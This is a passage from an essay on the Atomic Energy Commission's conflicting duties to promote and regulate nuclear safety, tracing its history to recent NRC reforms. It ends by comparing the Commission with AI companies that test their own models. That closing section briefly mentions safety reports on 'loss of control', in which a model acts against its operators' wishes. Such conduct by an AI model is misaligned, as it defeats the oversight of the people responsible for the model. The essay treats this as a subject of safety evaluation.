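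Nobody has to lie for this to happen, which is why the argument appeals to people who think the Commission's staff were mostly honest.

Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote atomic energy and to regulate its safety, but it always ranked defence above both duties. Some of what critics blame on a conflict between the two duties resulted from that ranking.

The claim about rewards is largely right. Walker writes that the Commission gave most of its attention and resources to developing weapons and promoting nuclear power, not to regulation. Chet Holifield told a 1959 hearing that civilian agencies struggled to get money from Congress and that it was "much easier, if it is for defense". But officials had a strong reason to prevent immediate harm, such as radiation burns in a town. Eugene Zuckert feared in 1953 that a single bad incident could end testing in the United States.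 The same reason did not apply to a thyroid cancer that appeared fifteen years later.

The Commission controlled much of the evidence in the early 1950s, when it ran the monitoring and kept many of the results secret. Its control later weakened. The Public Health Service had five stations testing milk for iodine in 1957 and sixty by the autumn of 1961, and university scientists were making their own measurements.

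Some of the most alarming fallout data, and some of the secrecy around it, came from the Defense Department. Letters that became public in 1959 showed that Herbert Loper, a department official, had sent Willard Libby findings on how long debris stayed in the stratosphere. The department thought it came down in two years or less, which Libby disputed. Debris that falls sooner is more radioactive because it has had less time to decay. The Commission had not published the findings, partly because it doubted them and partly because the department had classified them.

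John McCone, the businessman who had replaced Lewis Strauss as chairman, then ordered a review of the Commission's secret fallout records. The staff declassified what they could, including figures for the fission energy released by American, British and Soviet tests. A new chairman and angry members of Congress were enough to make the Commission more open, at least for a while, without any change in its legal duties.

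Officials often interpreted doubtful evidence in favour of testing, as they had when the sheep died. In 1963 Gordon Dunning opposed issuing Harold Knapp's paper on iodine partly because the Commission could not refute "unfounded accusations of unsafe operations" while sponsoring the paper. But officials also kept quiet about risks they believed were real. In February 1961 Charles Dunham told President John Kennedy that if testing had continued at its 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble". Mazuzan and Walker note that no Commission spokesman had ever said this publicly.

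### An official with two tasks

An economic theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains part of this behaviour. When an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure the results of only some, rewarding the measurable tasks draws the worker's attention away from the others. In one of the paper's examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

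A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work at a test site. An official has 100 hours to divide between advancing the tests and protecting the neighbours. The first hours on each task do the most good, so

value to the country = 10 × √(hours on testing) + 10 × √(hours on safety).

The best division is 50 hours each. But the official's superiors see the results of a test within days. A failure of safety may appear as an illness fifteen years later, when he has retired and nobody can trace the illness to his decision. He therefore gives safety less weight than testing. He moves hours from one task to the other until an extra hour on either would bring him the same benefit, which happens when

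hours on safety = weight² × hours on testing.

| Weight he gives safety, compared with testing | Hours on testing | Hours on safety | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 134 |
| A tenth | 99 | 1 | 109 |

An official who thinks only of his career might give safety a tenth of the weight and spend one hour on it. A more conscientious official who gives it half the weight spends 20 hours, still far fewer than 50.

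Holmstrom and Milgrom found two ways to reduce the problem. If an important task cannot be measured, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, because a worker who gains nothing by favouring one task will divide his time as the employer asks. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In Nevada, that would have meant a safety officer whose career did not depend on the test schedule.

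Another solution is to detect hazards sooner. A laboratory can find radioactive iodine in milk within days, long before anyone falls ill. But the Commission itself decided whether to test the milk, and an agency has little reason to develop a test whose results will mostly cause it trouble.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the theory to American government. He predicted that an agency would neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with a more measurable one. This can happen even if the agency's staff share Congress's aims and no industry has captured the agency. Better measurement could help, but an agency's traditions and its staff's professional training often hinder it. In his main example, the United States Forest Service was slow to collect information about wildlife because its staff saw their job as producing timber.

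The Commission's reliance on gamma readings fits this account well. Gamma meters were quick to use, the safety limits depended on them, and staff had spent years learning to interpret them. The theory explains concealment less well, because it is about how people divide their effort. The Commission put considerable effort into estimating the damage from reactor accidents and then withheld the results.

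*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) points to a different mechanism. It found that federal agencies balancing more programmes performed worse, largely because these agencies were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. Their staff may have to support a company and restrain it at the same time. This describes reactor licensing fairly well, but it fits weapons tests less well, since the Commission had to restrain itself.

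*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) examines the Minerals Management Service, which both leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. According to a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Carrigan's own research centre, he concluded that where the agency neglected safety, the direct cause was political and social pressure for more drilling. The agency's structure mattered because this pressure also reached the safety staff through their close work with the staff who granted leases.

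The demand for weapons came from outside the Commission, and the double mandate may have made the people judging safety feel that demand as strongly as anyone.

### Weapons, secrecy, doubt and belief

Presidents made the main decisions about testing. Harry Truman approved the Nevada site, and Dwight Eisenhower approved the extra shot of 1953. John Kennedy worried about fallout and put off new tests above ground, but resumed them in April 1962 after the Soviet Union exploded more than thirty bombs. In a poll that March, 66 per cent of Americans supported these tests and 25 per cent opposed them. Biber suggests that Congress may sometimes want an agency to neglect one of its goals. In that case, reorganising the agency will not help much, because it is following its instructions.

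The priority given to weapons explains why the government accepted risks near the site, but not why officials failed to take simple precautions. Telling families in St. George to use powdered milk for a few weeks would not have delayed any tests. Officials could have issued the warning and continued testing, unless they feared that the warning would turn people against the bomb.

Secrecy made it easier to act on that fear. The physicist Mark Goodman, who worked for the presidential committee on radiation experiments, gave several examples in a paper published with Joellenbeck's *Introduction to the Symposium* (1995). Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients without telling them what it was. After the war, officials classified a paper on the experiments because it might expose the government to lawsuits, and the Commission's insurance branch gained a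 formal role in deciding which documents to release.

The Army behaved similarly, although Congress had not asked it to regulate radiation. From 1949 to 1952 its Chemical Corps tested weapons in Utah that were meant to injure people with radioactive material. Defense officials kept the tests secret to avoid public "alarm" or "hysteria", and Goodman found no evidence of a genuine security reason. So an agency without a dual mandate could also hide a hazard to keep the public calm.

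Goodman also studied the Green Run, an intelligence experiment at Hanford in December 1949. Staff released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The risk turned out to be fairly small because cows were not grazing in winter. But Goodman found no document showing that anyone had weighed the risks against the benefits, and because the experiment was secret, no outsider could ask staff to do so.

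The scientific uncertainty about low doses was real and excuses much of the disagreement, but it does not explain why the Commission's public statements so often understated the danger. Officials who were merely unsure should have overstated it about as often. In private, their errors did go both ways. John Bugher's estimate for St. George after the Harry test was probably too high. In 1959, when the National Committee on Radiation Protection doubled its limit for strontium-90 in workers, a Commission staff member told McCone that the stricter old figure might be more valid. The public heard much less of this caution.

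Officials' fear of falling behind the Soviet Union was itself a cause, but it is hard to separate from the agency's structure, because scientists who thought the tests reckless were unlikely to join the Commission or rise in it.

Politics affected people's judgement too. Senator Clinton Anderson and Holifield, both Democrats, had criticised the Commission's handling of fallout under Eisenhower. When Kennedy resumed testing, they supported him and played down the danger, though their legal duties had not changed, and some Republicans took over as critics.

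The reactor cases help separate these causes. No war depended on building civilian power stations, and most of the technology was not secret. The Commission still approved the Fermi reactor over its advisers' doubts and withheld its new accident estimates. Military urgency cannot explain these decisions, so the duty to promote nuclear power must have been a large part of the reason.

### Hacker's defence of the test staff

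Barton Hacker, a historian who spent a decade in the Commission's records and the medical literature, gives the most favourable serious account of safety at the tests. According to Blackwell's summary of his book *Elements of Controversy*, he concluded that those responsible for safety took every precaution and that these largely worked. He was more critical of officials in Washington, who told the public there was no risk.

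His case begins with the standards. Doctors and technicians who worked with X-rays and radium had developed safety rules for themselves decades before the Commission existed. Hacker argued in the same 1995 symposium that these rules had mostly worked. The Commission took its basic limit from this tradition rather than inventing it to suit the weapons programme.

The doses from gamma rays were also low by the medical knowledge of the time. Hacker quotes a 1950 manual on the effects of a single dose to the whole body:

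| Dose (R) | Expected early effect |
|---|---|
| 0–25 | No obvious injury |
| 25–50 | Possible changes in the blood, no serious injury |
| 50–100 | Some injury, no disability |
| 100–200 | Injury, possible disability |
| 200–400 | Certain injury and disability, possible death |
| 400 | Death of half the people exposed |

By this table, the exposures at St. George (about 4 R in all) and even at Riverside Cabins were too low to cause obvious injury. Hacker names only a few cases in which fallout gave people enough radiation to make them ill at once, chiefly the Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen exposed in 1954. Keeping such cases rare through a hundred open-air explosions in Nevada was a considerable achievement. It required monitors, roadblocks, weather forecasts and many postponed shots, precautions that often irritated the test group.

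Hacker is right about quick injuries from gamma rays, which critics of the Commission should acknowledge more often. His argument is much weaker for iodine in milk. He wrote that the low doses "certainly produced no evident damage to health", despite what he called controversial studies of disease in the region. But the Utah schoolchildren with the largest thyroid doses had more thyroid disease, and the milk was not tested, despite the claim of "every precaution".

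Incentives could also explain his division between careful staff in Nevada and overconfident spokesmen in Washington. The test staff would have taken the blame for an injury on the day of a shot, so they worked hard to prevent such injuries. Few people in either place would have been held responsible for a cancer caused by the tests.

### Agencies that built no bombs

In 1959 the government had a chance to move radiation safety away from the Commission, when a committee advising the Surgeon General recommended giving the Public Health Service "ultimate authority" over it. The committee's chairman, the radiologist Russell Morgan, had written that the Commission "in its zeal" to promote atomic energy might lose sight of safety. His colleagues softened the criticism but kept the statement that giving one agency both jobs was "unwise". They had some stake in the outcome, since most worked in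 public health and their plan called for about $50 million in spending by the Service over five years.

Eisenhower asked for advice from the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the organisation of federal agencies. The Bureau agreed that the charge of a conflict of interest required some change to restore public confidence. But it didn't want "the whole future of the use of radiation" to depend on officials whose main mission was public health. Health officials might be as one-sided as the Commission, because nobody would blame them for a weapon or power station that the country failed to build.

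As a result, Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council in August 1959. Its first members were the chairman of the Commission and the secretaries of defense, commerce, and health, education and welfare. Congress soon added the secretary of labor. The Council advised the President on radiation standards but had no legal power over other agencies. In the spring of 1960, it had only one full-time staff member. It refused to let Congress see its papers. McCone told his staff that the change would have "no effect" on what the Commission was doing.

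The Council was still somewhat more cautious and more candid than the Commission had been. In 1961 it cut the guideline for the public's exposure to iodine-131 to a third of the earlier level in air and a seventh in water. In June 1962 it published the first official estimate of how many Americans fallout would harm. It attributed about 40 of the country's 1.7 million deaths each year to cancer or leukemia from fallout, and expected 110 serious birth defects over thirty years. The Council still called the risk small, but readers could now judge it from the figures.

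However, the Council backed away from its guidelines when they became inconvenient. It had written them for "normal peacetime operations". In the summer of 1962, after iodine in some of Utah's milk rose far above the guideline, the Commission insisted that the guidelines did not apply to weapons tests, while Public Health Service officials argued that they should. The Council largely sided with the Commission. The Council's chairman, Anthony Celebrezze, who was also the health secretary, called the states' efforts to reduce iodine in milk "premature action". That September the Council added that such measures might do more harm than good at exposures anywhere near the guidelines.

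The following year the Council considered a separate guideline for fallout, ten times higher than the existing one. Above that level, officials would seriously consider protecting the milk supply. The Commission objected that even this was too inflexible, and the Council failed to agree. The weapons agencies held two of the Council's seats, so its actions are poor evidence of what an independent regulator would have done.

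The Public Health Service was more independent but not consistently more open. After 1959 it took over informing the public about fallout, and it regularly assured people that the levels were not a major health hazard. Its researchers had already agreed not to warn the uranium miners, and it later left Edward Weiss's leukemia paper unpublished. When a committee of five reviewed Knapp's final draft, four members voted to publish it, including two from the Commission's own laboratories, and the Service's representative voted against.

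In June 1962 Congressman Melvin Price, who chaired the hearings recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* (1962), complained that "as usual" someone was withholding a report. The report, by the Surgeon General's advisory committee, dealt with ways to protect people from fallout. His accusation seems a little unfair, because the Surgeon General and the White House science adviser had received the report only the month before. The Public Health Service released it soon after a labour federation accused the government of suppressing it. But the White House was reviewing the Service's work on fallout, so moving a job from the Commission to the Service did not remove it from the President's influence.

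State officials had more freedom to act. When iodine levels rose in Minnesota in 1962, the state health department and the dairy industry offered farmers extra money to take cows off pasture. Robert Barr, a state health official, said, "I don't intend to sit in Minnesota and watch the radioactive iodine rise" while the Council deliberated. The programme had mixed results because most of the farmers who joined had poor pasture, but Minnesota had acted even though officials there did not consider the levels a major hazard. Utah, where readings had exceeded the guideline many times over, also acted, though late. Officials in both states had dairy industries to protect, but they did not run a weapons programme or answer to the President.

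### The British comparison

Britain also had a dual mandate. From 1954 the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority designed the country's bombs, made its plutonium and ran its reactors. British delegates had been more cautious than the Americans about exposure limits in 1953, but caution was easier for them because Britain tested its bombs in Australia and the Pacific, and few British voters lived downwind.

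British officials stopped the sale of contaminated milk within days of the Windscale fire in 1957, which shows that a country with a double mandate could act quickly. Admitting contamination was easier after an accident at one plant than after a planned explosion that the government meant to repeat.

But Britain was not always more candid. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the full report of the inquiry into the fire because he feared it would damage his efforts to renew nuclear cooperation with the United States. He released a shorter account, and the full report stayed secret for thirty years. Macmillan, like the president in Washington, had his own reasons for controlling the news, and a separate safety agency under him might not have been free to publish the report either.

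### What a separate regulator could have changed

A separate regulator would probably not have ended testing in Nevada, because presidents, Congress and most of the public wanted the weapons. But such a regulator could have changed what people near the site knew and how they responded.

Milk is the clearest example. In Knapp's model, a family that stopped drinking local milk three days after the fallout arrived would have swallowed about 87 per cent less iodine. Stopping after a week would have halved the amount. A regulator with its own instruments in the dairy towns could have found the problem in time to prevent most of the dose, with almost no disruption to the weapons programme. It could also have published the gamma readings, and investigated the sheep deaths without having to defend the tests in court.

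The regulator would have needed more power than the Public Health Service had as the Commission's off-site monitor. It would have had to set its own limits, publish without White House permission, and learn the time and expected path of each cloud in advance. The last requirement would have been difficult to meet. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a mathematical study of how governments assign conflicting tasks, shows that keeping them in one agency can be better when the work needs close coordination. If the test group had kept the monitors at a distance, they might have arrived too late.

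Biber distinguishes between an outside agency that can only comment on another's decisions and one that can block them. Commenting takes little effort, but the other agency can easily ignore it, as the Council's history shows. A power to block forces the other agency to pay attention, but it also leads to delay and lawsuits. In the early 1950s Congress would hardly have let a health official veto a weapons test.

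The Budget Bureau suggested a more modest change in 1959. The health secretary would report to the President on the health effects of weapons testing, and the President would consider the report along with everything else before authorising tests. He could still have approved them, but officials responsible for public health would have told him what harm they expected.

A separate regulator could plausibly have changed more in nuclear power. It would have had no reason to hide the accident estimates to protect the insurance law or the industry's reputation. With its own research money, it could have tested emergency cooling without waiting for the division developing new reactors. It could also have refused the Fermi permit until the company had answered the safety committee's questions, since waiting would only have delayed the project.

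## What did dividing the Commission in 1975 change, and has the division lasted?

The division gave civilian nuclear power a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with no duty to promote it, but left one agency responsible for both nuclear weapons and the safety of weapons work. The NRC was more open than its predecessor but still sometimes put a company's costs ahead of caution. Very few of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have opened. Since 2024, Congress and President Donald Trump have made the growth of nuclear power one of the NRC's concerns again.

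### What Congress separated and what it left together

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission and separated licensing "from the performance of the other functions". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing on 19 January 1975. It is headed by five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. Congress kept the old grounds for removing them: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

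Nearly everything else went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Administration received the weapons programme, still under a serving military officer, and the research on radiation and health. One assistant administrator oversaw environment and safety, another oversaw national security, and both reported to the same administrator. Congress also specified that the NRC's powers did not limit the Administration's responsibility for the safety of its own work. For people living near a weapons plant or the Nevada site, the same agency therefore still ran the work and oversaw its safety.

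Congress gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulators no longer had to ask the reactor developers for money, a problem that the emergency cooling hearings had exposed. But the Administration still owned most of the laboratories, and Congress expected the NRC to buy research from it. Congress also required company directors and officers who learned of a serious safety defect to report it immediately, and set a fine for those who knowingly failed to do so.

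The weapons plants had no outside safety body of their own until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board can inspect plants and publish recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and the Secretary of Energy can reject its recommendations. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The company that had run the plant for the Department of Energy pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992.

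### Health studies of nuclear workers

The Energy Department also inherited the studies of workers at Hanford and other plants, including the one the government had taken from Thomas Mancuso. Through the 1980s the department paid for this research, chose who did it and controlled the records. Some members of Congress and outside scientists objected that an employer was investigating whether it had harmed its own workers.

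In 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins asked an advisory panel to review the programme. The panel recommended giving the main studies to the health department, and the two departments agreed on the transfer around the end of 1990. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health took over the long-term research on workers, while the Energy Department kept routine health monitoring. Health officials could now choose the research questions and publish the results, but the Energy Department, the agency they were studying, still paid for the research and so influenced how much they could do.

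### Was the new regulator too close to the industry?

The NRC began fairly well. In 1979 it made two decisions that would have been difficult for the officials at the old Commission who had misled the public about the 1965 accident estimates. The first concerned a large study of reactor accident risks, which the old Commission had started and the NRC had published in October 1975. Outside reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainties, and in January the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

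On 28 March 1979, about two weeks after that order, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Much the same sequence had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but operators there stopped the leak in time. The NRC knew about the Ohio incident but had not made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

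A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. This was not surprising, since the NRC was only four years old and many of its staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

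Habits inherited from the AEC are harder to blame for the NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2001. NRC staff suspected cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

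The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the company money was a major reason for the delay. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. The staff had not known about the hole, but they had thought an earlier inspection was needed and agreed to a later one. No law required the NRC to promote nuclear power, so the dual mandate cannot explain this decision. Regulators deal with the same companies every day, depend on them for information, and have to justify the cost of every shutdown.

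### Aviation and offshore drilling

Two other American agencies lost a conflicting duty after a disaster, with similarly mixed results. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics accused the FAA of having been too easy on the airline. Congress removed the promotional duty that October. The legislators who settled the final text mainly wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict, and said they did not intend the FAA to change its organisation or functions.

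The FAA still relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of certifying aircraft. Boeing's staff did this work for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software from the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Deaths on American airlines did fall greatly after 1996, but better technology and shared safety data probably explain more of the decline than a change in a law's wording.

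The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill, the Interior Department moved royalty collection to another office. In October 2011 it placed leasing and safety regulation in separate bureaus, both under the same assistant secretary.

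Safety inspectors no longer worked for the people selling leases, and in 2016 the department issued stricter rules for controlling wells. But that same year, Congress's auditors found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, the department relaxed parts of the new rules. Separating the bureaus had removed one source of pressure on inspectors to favor drilling, but political leaders could still apply it.

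### Was the new regulator too slow and costly?

The opposite criticism is that a body charged only with safety has no reason to care whether anyone builds a reactor. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget had made this argument in 1959 against giving the health service responsibility for radiation. People blame the regulator if a nuclear plant has an accident, but if the plant never opens and a coal plant runs in its place, the people made ill by the smoke do not know that a licensing decision contributed.

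President Trump adopted this argument in his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He counted 133 completed reactors whose construction the government had authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

The NRC is only part of the reason so few reactors have been built since 1975. Orders collapsed that year, the agency's first, mainly because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through the end of the decade. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, while building them took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion.

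Better evidence against the NRC is the work it caused before and during construction. After Three Mile Island, it required many changes to half-built plants, at the stage when changes cost the most. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor design and received final certification in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million on the design and the application. Its first American project was still canceled later that year because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far.

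Some of the other accusations are weaker. The President wrote that charging by the hour gave the NRC "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". But the fees repay a budget that Congress sets, so the staff gain little by working slowly. The free-market Mackinac Center's essay *Trump's (other) nuclear option* describes the NRC as "ostensibly created to foster" the growth of nuclear energy, but Congress deliberately gave that job to the other agency.

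The NRC probably made new designs slower and more expensive to develop, but it was not the main reason the country stopped building reactors. A regulator that ignores the benefits of what it regulates can demand too much. Congress can correct this by setting deadlines or deciding how much risk is acceptable, without asking the people who judge a reactor's safety to want it built.

### New instructions for the NRC

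In July 2024 President Joe Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which had bipartisan support. In the act, Congress told the NRC to regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC's commissioners adopted a new mission statement, under which the agency protects the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

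The new wording restored a little of the old arrangement. Its purpose is similar to that of Congress's 1954 instruction that the Commission impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation on some reactors. But the word "unnecessarily" still lets the NRC require whatever is needed for safety, and Congress did not tell it to encourage companies to build reactors.

The 2025 order went much further. The President wrote that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The NRC must consider in its licensing decisions how more nuclear power would benefit the economy and national security. Commissioner Harold Vance reasoned in much the same way about the Fermi permit, and the order makes such reasoning official policy. The order comes closer to a dual mandate than anything since 1975, but a president cannot change the law by order, and applicants must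 still show adequate protection of the public.

The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, with caps on fees to enforce the limit. Three weeks later the President dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners, without citing any of the grounds for removal that Congress had listed. The dismissal probably affected the NRC's independence as much as any of the new wording, since the remaining commissioners could see that they might be dismissed too if they displeased him.

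Two procedural changes followed in the autumn of 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the NRC now aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, where they had often taken several. Hearings will begin once the NRC accepts an objection for argument, even if the staff have not finished their technical review. Opponents may therefore have to begin their case before seeing all of the staff's analysis. Congress had also asked for faster hearings, and the standards for a licence stay the same, so this change does not bring back the old conflict between promotion and safety regulation.

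The second change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warnings about the Fermi reactor the Commission had kept private. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supported the change, and its members have limited time, but a narrower review is less likely to catch trivial details of the kind that caused the Fermi accident.

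### Reactors approved by the Energy Department

The order was one of four on nuclear power that the President signed that day. Their aims included having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, according to the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*. Another required the Energy Department to set up a programme for approving test reactors outside its own laboratories. The department is therefore responsible for both expanding nuclear power and judging whether these reactors are safe.

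The President also wanted the NRC to rely on those judgements. In the order, he told it to look "solely" at risks arising from the new use of designs that the Energy Department or the military had tested successfully. The NRC's final rule, issued in October 2026, is more cautious. A company applying for a commercial licence may cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that its design works, but it must show how that evidence meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards.

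Of the recent changes, this one restores the most of the old structure. In 1974 Congress required an NRC licence for any new departmental reactor meant to show that a design suited commercial use. Companies can now test a design under the department's authority and use the results to seek a commercial licence, which is very close to the case Congress wanted the NRC to judge from the start. Using real test results makes sense, since one complaint in the emergency cooling dispute was that there were too few of them. The NRC also still makes the final decision, but its staff will find it harder to question a design that another part of the government has already approved and wants built.

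### Radiation limits and the linear no-threshold model

Regulators developed the Commission's 1971 targets for releases from reactors into a general rule that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Even a company already under the legal limit had to reduce doses further if it could do so at a reasonable cost.

ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, because reducing a small dose is worthwhile only if small doses do some harm. The President's order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model. In July 2026, it proposed dropping ALARA but described the methods behind its existing standards as "sound". *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that the NRC kept the model because no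 alternative had enough scientific agreement behind it to be used in regulation.

The limits below are in rems, a unit that adjusts the absorbed dose for the type of radiation and the organs exposed. For gamma rays over the whole body, 1 rem equals 1 rad. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly limit | 5 rem, unless the NRC grants an exemption | 5 rem, or up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
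| Public's yearly limit | 100 millirem | 100 millirem, with exceptions case by case |
| Public dose from a plant's releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or more if the company justifies it by cost, but below 100 |
| Doses below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Specific precautions at specific doses |

The new allowance for workers averages the dose over a longer period, as the Commission did around the Nevada site in the early 1950s. The NRC estimates that the higher limit on releases would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. The total doses are easy to work out:

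10 millirem × 70 years = 0.7 rem, and 25 millirem × 70 years = 1.75 rem.

The NRC's figures therefore imply roughly one fatal cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive 1 rem. Its estimate rises in proportion to dose, as in the model the President rejected. Very few people would receive a dose as high as the limit, because the limit applies to a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary.

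The NRC's best argument is that some companies apply ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". The agency says they differ widely in how much they spend to avoid the same dose, and generally spend well over the amount it recommends. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, an Associated Press report by McDermott (2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave another example. A worker in full protective clothing and a respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a small dose of radiation.

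But Higley also identified the main weakness in the proposal. The international radiation committee recommends that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average. The United States could keep its limit at 5 because ALARA held actual doses far below it. At the NRC's implied rate of risk, a worker who received 5 rem every year for 30 years would have

150 rem ÷ 2,000 = 0.075, or a 7.5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer from the radiation.

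The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low without ALARA because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. They may be right, but if ALARA is dropped, the dose limit itself has to protect people, as Gofman and Tamplin said in 1969 that a limit should.

The savings look modest. The NRC estimates that the whole industry would save about $9.5 million a year, or about $100,000 for each American power reactor if all the savings went to those reactors. Amir Bahadori, a radiation specialist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that workers who felt less safe might demand higher pay, cancelling out the savings. He broadly approved of the NRC's response to the order, but noted that it had left out important studies that support the linear model.

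Dropping ALARA alone does not restore the dual mandate, since the same body would still set the limits. But in a proposal about radiation and health, the NRC cited global competition in artificial intelligence and other technologies that need a lot of electricity as a reason for "urgent action". That competition, like the Soviet threat in the 1950s, has no bearing on how dangerous a dose of radiation is.

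The Energy Department, which sets the radiation rules for its own workers and weapons plants, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the department adopted no direct replacement and cited "economic and operational burdens" among its reasons. The NRC had to publish its reasoning and its estimate of the extra cancers, and take public comments until 31 August. In March, NRC officials expected to finish all the rules the order required by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, listed 17 February 2027 as the date for the final radiation rule.

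## How far does the comparison with AI developers hold?

AI companies test their own models for danger, hold most of the evidence, and decide how much of it to publish. The Atomic Energy Commission did much the same with fallout. But no law requires these companies to promote AI, they have rivals, and people they harm can sue them. They have published some findings that reflect badly on their work. The comparison therefore holds better for control of the evidence than for motive or candour.

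### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have compared AI companies with the Commission as a judge of its own safety. Most nuclear comparisons are with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have cited the agency as an example, and rejects the analogy. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, considers the comparison in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. This debate is mostly about how countries can restrain one another, which has little to do with whether a developer can judge the safety of its own product.

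Writers who do mention the Commission draw different lessons from it. An essay in The National Interest (2025) treats the 1954 Act as a model because it gave the country a central regulator that encouraged commercial development. Under the same law, the Commission approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts. The Spectator Australia contrasts the Commission with the regulation of electricity, which has separate rules for houses and toasters and no general code. That is a sensible objection to having one regulator for every use of AI, but it leaves open who should test a general-purpose model before a company sells it to many industries.

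The closest match to the Commission would be a government that built advanced AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project have a safety board modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The board would decide whether training or using a model was technically safe, and would leave strategy to others.

### How the companies assess their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports, often called system cards, on their major models. Company staff choose and run most of the tests, and executives normally decide whether to release the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes. Google also had outsiders test for misuse.

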